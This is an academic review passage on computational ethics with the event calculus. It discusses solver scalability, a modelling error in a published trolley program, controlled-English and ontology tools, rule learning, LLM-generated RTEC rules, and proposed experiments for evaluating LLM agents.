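In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated and checked two trolley cases in about four seconds in total, though the cases have only 39 and 38 formulas. Their group's program took twice as long to derive a single belief about reluctance. These speeds would be fast enough for deciding whether to give a tablet, but too slow for stopping a visitor two steps from a lift shaft.

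Faster computers help, but a real ward would need many more than 39 formulas. First-order logic is also undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine for every set of formulas whether a given conclusion follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems for this reason. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to verify software despite the same difficulty, and they suggest building a library of common proof patterns.

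Berreby and colleagues avoid undecidability by using answer set programming (ASP) with a finite set of time points, but their 2015 paper gives no running times. The usual weakness of ASP is grounding, the step before solving in which a solver such as clingo replaces every variable in a rule with every value it could take, producing a separate copy of the rule for each combination. The inertia rule in the tablet program involves one fluent and one time step, so doubling the number of time points doubles the number of copies. Wang and colleagues use a clipping rule that involves three time points: the start of a period, its end and a moment in between. For an event that could happen at any time, this rule has 10 copies with five time points and about 167 million with 1,001.

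Quantities add to the problem. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modeller who needs more precision may have to change from seconds to milliseconds. Suppose a program represents the level of a drug with the whole numbers from 0 to 100. An hour then contains about 364,000 combinations of level and time in one-second steps, and about 364 million in one-millisecond steps.

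### Solvers that start from the question

Goal-directed solvers don't need grounding. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) uses one called s(CASP), which starts from a question and works backwards through only the rules needed to answer it. It keeps variables as variables and records only the limits on their values. If somebody turns a light on at time 10 and off at time 20, and we ask when it is on, s(CASP) answers with one interval, after 10 and up to 20, instead of a list of time points.

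However, s(CASP) may never finish answering a query. In *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026) show this with a bank that charges a single fee if a customer's balance drops below 1,000. A customer with 10,000 withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20. The new balance of 500 holds at every moment after 20 but not at 20 itself, so in continuous time there is no first moment to charge the fee. To prove that the bank charges it at some moment, s(CASP) has to check whether the bank had already charged it earlier, then whether it had done so earlier still, and so on for ever. It never answers even a question about the balance at time 5, before either withdrawal.

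This problem affects 14 of the 15 examples that Vašíček and colleagues list, nearly all of which are standard examples or variants of them. It comes mainly from events that occur as soon as their conditions hold, and ethical programs depend on such events. For example, a rule that a robot calls a nurse once when a patient's pain passes a threshold has the same form as the rule for the bank's fee. The modeller can solve the problem by adding a small delay before the event, and s(CASP) now has an option that detects these loops, stops and issues a warning.

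The hybrid method is a compromise that grounds only the steps at which something happens and leaves times and quantities to a separate solver for linear constraints. Two events need the same number of steps whether they are a second or a year apart, so a modeller doesn't have to choose between hourly and monthly steps. Vašíček and colleagues report that larger ranges of times and values did not slow the method down. But the program adds steps until it finds a solution, and it is certain to stop only if there is one. If every plan open to a robot breaks some duty, the search will continue until it reaches a limit that the modeller has set.

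Specialised programs can handle far more data. One of these, the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), processes streams of events and stores the intervals during which each fluent holds. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, ran it on an ordinary PC with 16 GB of memory, using datasets of up to 15 million items. The largest dataset consists of position signals from ships near Brest. RTEC could track a hospital robot's current duties and detect when the robot breaks one, but it follows only the events that actually occur, so it doesn't compare the robot's options.

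### Robots and real systems

When Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrated weakness of will on real robots, the designers supplied the duty, the forbidden desire and the conflict between them. The demonstration therefore tested reasoning from a given description, but not whether a robot could recognise such a conflict on a ward. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested double effect only in simulation and left deployment in existing systems for future work.

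The papers on the medical dilemma, the car wreck and the burning office building don't describe a deployed system either, but a company or hospital could be using one without having published anything about it.

Vašíček and colleagues translated the published specification of a real medical device into the event calculus and found several inconsistencies and a violation of a safety property. They were checking the device's design, not its ethics, and the device itself doesn't reason with the calculus. Hospitals could check a care robot's rules in the same way before letting it onto a ward, when a slow solver would matter much less than while the robot is working.

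### A train in two places

A fast solver doesn't help if the description is wrong. For example, Berreby and colleagues printed trolley output in which the train is on both tracks at time 1. Throwing the switch at time 0 moves the train onto the side track. But the train's forward movement is an automatic event whose precondition also holds at time 0, so the train also moves along the main track.

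Each of these rules is reasonable on its own. The program lacks a constraint that a train can't be in two places:

```
:- holds(on(train,X),T), holds(on(train,Y),T), X != Y.
```

In the printed output, the five workmen survive because an event with higher priority stops the train on the main track at time 1. But the only priority rule in the paper gives a crash priority over a movement, and no crash is possible at time 1. Under the printed rules alone, both copies of the train keep moving, and at time 4 one hits the walker and the other hits the five workmen. The program would still permit throwing the switch, even though six people would die instead of one. The rules on means and proportionality apply only to actions that have both a good and a bad effect, and throwing the switch would no longer prevent anything.

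The constraint would have revealed the mistake, because the program would then have had no answer set. Giving the switch priority over the train's movement would introduce another error, because in this program an event can't occur when a higher-priority event is possible, even if that other event doesn't occur. Throwing the switch is also possible when the agent pushes the onlooker instead, so the train wouldn't move in that case either. Since each position lasts for only one time point, the train would have no position at time 1, nobody would die, and the program would permit the push. A rule that stops the movement only when the agent throws the switch avoids this.

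The listing also names the same thing inconsistently in two places. It exempts `trainOn(B)` from inertia, but the other rules use `on(train,B)` for the train's position. The priority rule uses `run(B)`, although the event is `run(train,B)`. A solver treats these as different terms, so it wouldn't report an error. The printed output doesn't show the effects of these slips, so Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a corrected version.

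### Controlled English and ontologies

The ready-made files from *Event calculus answer set programming* contain only the general axioms, so the modeller still has to write the domain description. The second train came from that description.

Wang and colleagues let people write this description in restricted English. Users can enter if-then rules, such as "if a young child has an unexplained fever, a doctor checks the child for dehydration", and mark variables with a dollar sign, as in "$doctor" and "$patient". The system achieved 100% correctness on a set of clinical guidelines for urinary tract infections and 99.3% on the action tasks in bAbI, a collection of short stories with questions such as where somebody is or what they are carrying.

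The restrictions prevent some misunderstandings. An author can't mix "and" with "or" in one factual sentence, because "a sandwich or a salad and a drink" is ambiguous. But authors have to distinguish "not" from "not provable", which is hard for anyone without training in logic. A rule for patients who are *not* allergic to a drug requires evidence that they aren't allergic, whereas a rule for patients whose allergy is *not provable* doesn't. Knowledge engineers also have to define the system's concepts and annotate example sentences before anyone else can use it.

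An ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, can help modellers remember what to include. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) presents an ontology for applied ethics that covers an action's agents, the principles it upholds or violates, and the severity and duration of its consequences. An ethicist helped develop the first version and later helped model a medical case. The ontology's rules classify an action as morally right, wrong or grey, but only as an indication. ApplE doesn't use the event calculus and can't work out what a tablet does to a patient. It could prompt a modeller to enter the severity of a side effect, but only if the modeller knows about the side effect.

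### Learning rules from examples

A learning program can find some of the rules itself. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) combine a language model with a rule learner called ILASP. The language model turns each sentence of a story into a logical fact, such as that John got an apple at time 3 or dropped a football at time 6. ILASP uses these facts, and the correct answers to questions about them, to look for general rules, for example that getting an object initiates carrying it and dropping the object terminates the carrying. An earlier system scored 99.68% on bAbI, but its users had to specify the form of the rules and supply background knowledge for each task. Borroto and colleagues generate the form of the rules automatically.

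These stories are much simpler than a hospital ward, where an effect may take weeks to appear or depend on a rare combination of drugs. A learning system also needs examples of what it should learn, and a hospital can't deliberately make fatal mistakes to provide them.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply rule learning to the moral judgements themselves. A trainer gives a customer service chatbot sample answers and labels each as ethical or unethical. In the first example, the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight, although there is no good evidence for this. The learner's first rule is

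```
unethical(V) :- answer(V).
```

which condemns every answer the chatbot could give. After an example of an acceptable answer, the learner adds the condition that the answer lacks supporting evidence. A later revision adds a second rule, against answers that spread a false belief.

An agent that acted on the early rule would never answer a customer, which shows how much the learned rules depend on the choice and order of the examples. By supplying facts such as "exploits emotions" and "spreads a false belief", the trainer also does much of the moral interpretation before learning begins, as with the labels in Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley program. Dyoub and colleagues used few examples, reported no accuracy figures and left testing in real conversations for later.

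### Rules written by language models

Kouvaras and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write complete sets of RTEC rules from English descriptions. They chose seven applications, whose hand-written versions have between 9 and 32 rules each. Three are protocols for negotiation, voting and argumentation, which include obligations, permissions and penalties, and one is a set of clinical guidelines. They ran each model five times per application.

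They measured accuracy by comparing the intervals derived from the generated rules with those derived from the hand-written ones. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the two agree completely and falls with both false and missing results. In all six applications with data, at least one model scored 1 or almost 1. Claude scored 1 in four and almost 1 in a fifth, and GPT-5 scored 1 in the argumentation protocol. There were no data for the clinical guidelines, but the generated rules were almost identical to the hand-written ones.

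| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | Claude let a concession take effect only if it was unobjectionable and nobody objected, when either was enough | concessions take effect too rarely |
| Missing rule | Gemini omitted the rule that clears votes before a new round | old votes remain and may affect later results |
| Extra argument | GPT-5 and Gemini added the merchant to a customer's duty to send a payment order to a server | same intervals, but slower reasoning and a lower score |
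| Superfluous rule | GPT-5 wrote separate rules for ending each stage of a motion, which RTEC does automatically | almost none |

The first two errors could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose a robot may restrain a patient if she has consented or is in immediate danger. With "and" instead of "or", it would have to stand by while a patient who hadn't consented walked towards an open lift shaft. If the rule that ends consent is missing, inertia carries a patient's consent forward, and the robot would still be allowed to restrain her a year later.

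These scores measure how well the models translated rules that the prompts had already described in words. The prompts also numbered the alternatives and warned the models when a definition would follow later. Gemini left out the rule for clearing votes even though the prompt stated when to clear them. A model that translated perfectly would still reproduce any gap in the description, and the study didn't ask the models to find missing side effects or preconditions. The best model also varied between applications, and Kouvaras and colleagues could identify it only because they had hand-written rules for comparison, which a hospital with a new robot wouldn't have.

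They still have a good argument for dividing the work this way. A language model would be slow and expensive if it had to reason about every new event in a large stream, but it has to write the rules only once. They plan to send the RTEC compiler's analysis of the rules back to the model so it can revise them. This could catch structural mistakes, such as a missing link between two fluents, but probably not a plausible rule that is medically wrong.

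### Reading a proof

Dyoub and colleagues argue that explicit rules make an agent transparent and accountable, because people can understand the rules and the agent can use them to explain its choices. Goal-directed solvers help provide such explanations. According to *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021), s(CASP) returns a proof tree that justifies each answer. Vašíček and colleagues consider such explanations crucial when engineers use the results as evidence for certifying a device.

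The trolley output supports this claim but also gives reason for caution. It has 18 lines, and a careful reader can find the second train in them. That would be much harder if a neural network had produced the verdict. But the paper appeared with the second train still in the output. A reader who skips to the lines about the prevented crash and the permissible switch will find what the doctrine of double effect leads them to expect, and may miss the second train.

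A proof is least helpful when a rule is missing, because it contains only the rules that the program used. In the consent example, the proof would show that the patient consented, that no event terminated her consent and that it therefore still holds. Every step is valid, so to find the mistake a reviewer has to realise that discharge from hospital should have ended her consent. Proving that the program is correct doesn't help either. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* proves that its program finds exactly the causes that its definition implies, but if the modeller leaves out an effect of a drug, the program will correctly apply the definition to the wrong facts.

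### A test for present-day agents

An experiment could show whether the method helps an agent that runs on a language model. Nurses and ethicists would write new cases for a simulated hospital and decide in advance what each action causes and which actions are acceptable. The agent would handle every case in three ways: unaided, with extra time to reason in ordinary language, and by writing an event calculus description that a solver evaluates before the agent acts. In a fourth condition, experts would write the description instead, to separate the agent's translation errors from weaknesses in the ethical rules.

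The researchers would count the harmful actions the agent performs, the acceptable ones it wrongly rejects and the hours of human work. In some cases, the right decision should depend on a side effect that the description doesn't mention, because testing only translation wouldn't show whether the agent would think of it. If the agent does no better with the solver than with extra time to reason, the solver isn't worth the additional work.

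Testing whether proofs help people requires a second experiment. Researchers would give half of the models errors like those in the table, then ask reviewers to approve or reject each model's decisions. One group would see only the decision, another would see an explanation in ordinary language, and a third would see the proof. The proofs are useful if the third group rejects more of the wrong decisions without rejecting more of the right ones. If that group approves more of the wrong decisions than the others do, the proofs make reviewers too trusting.
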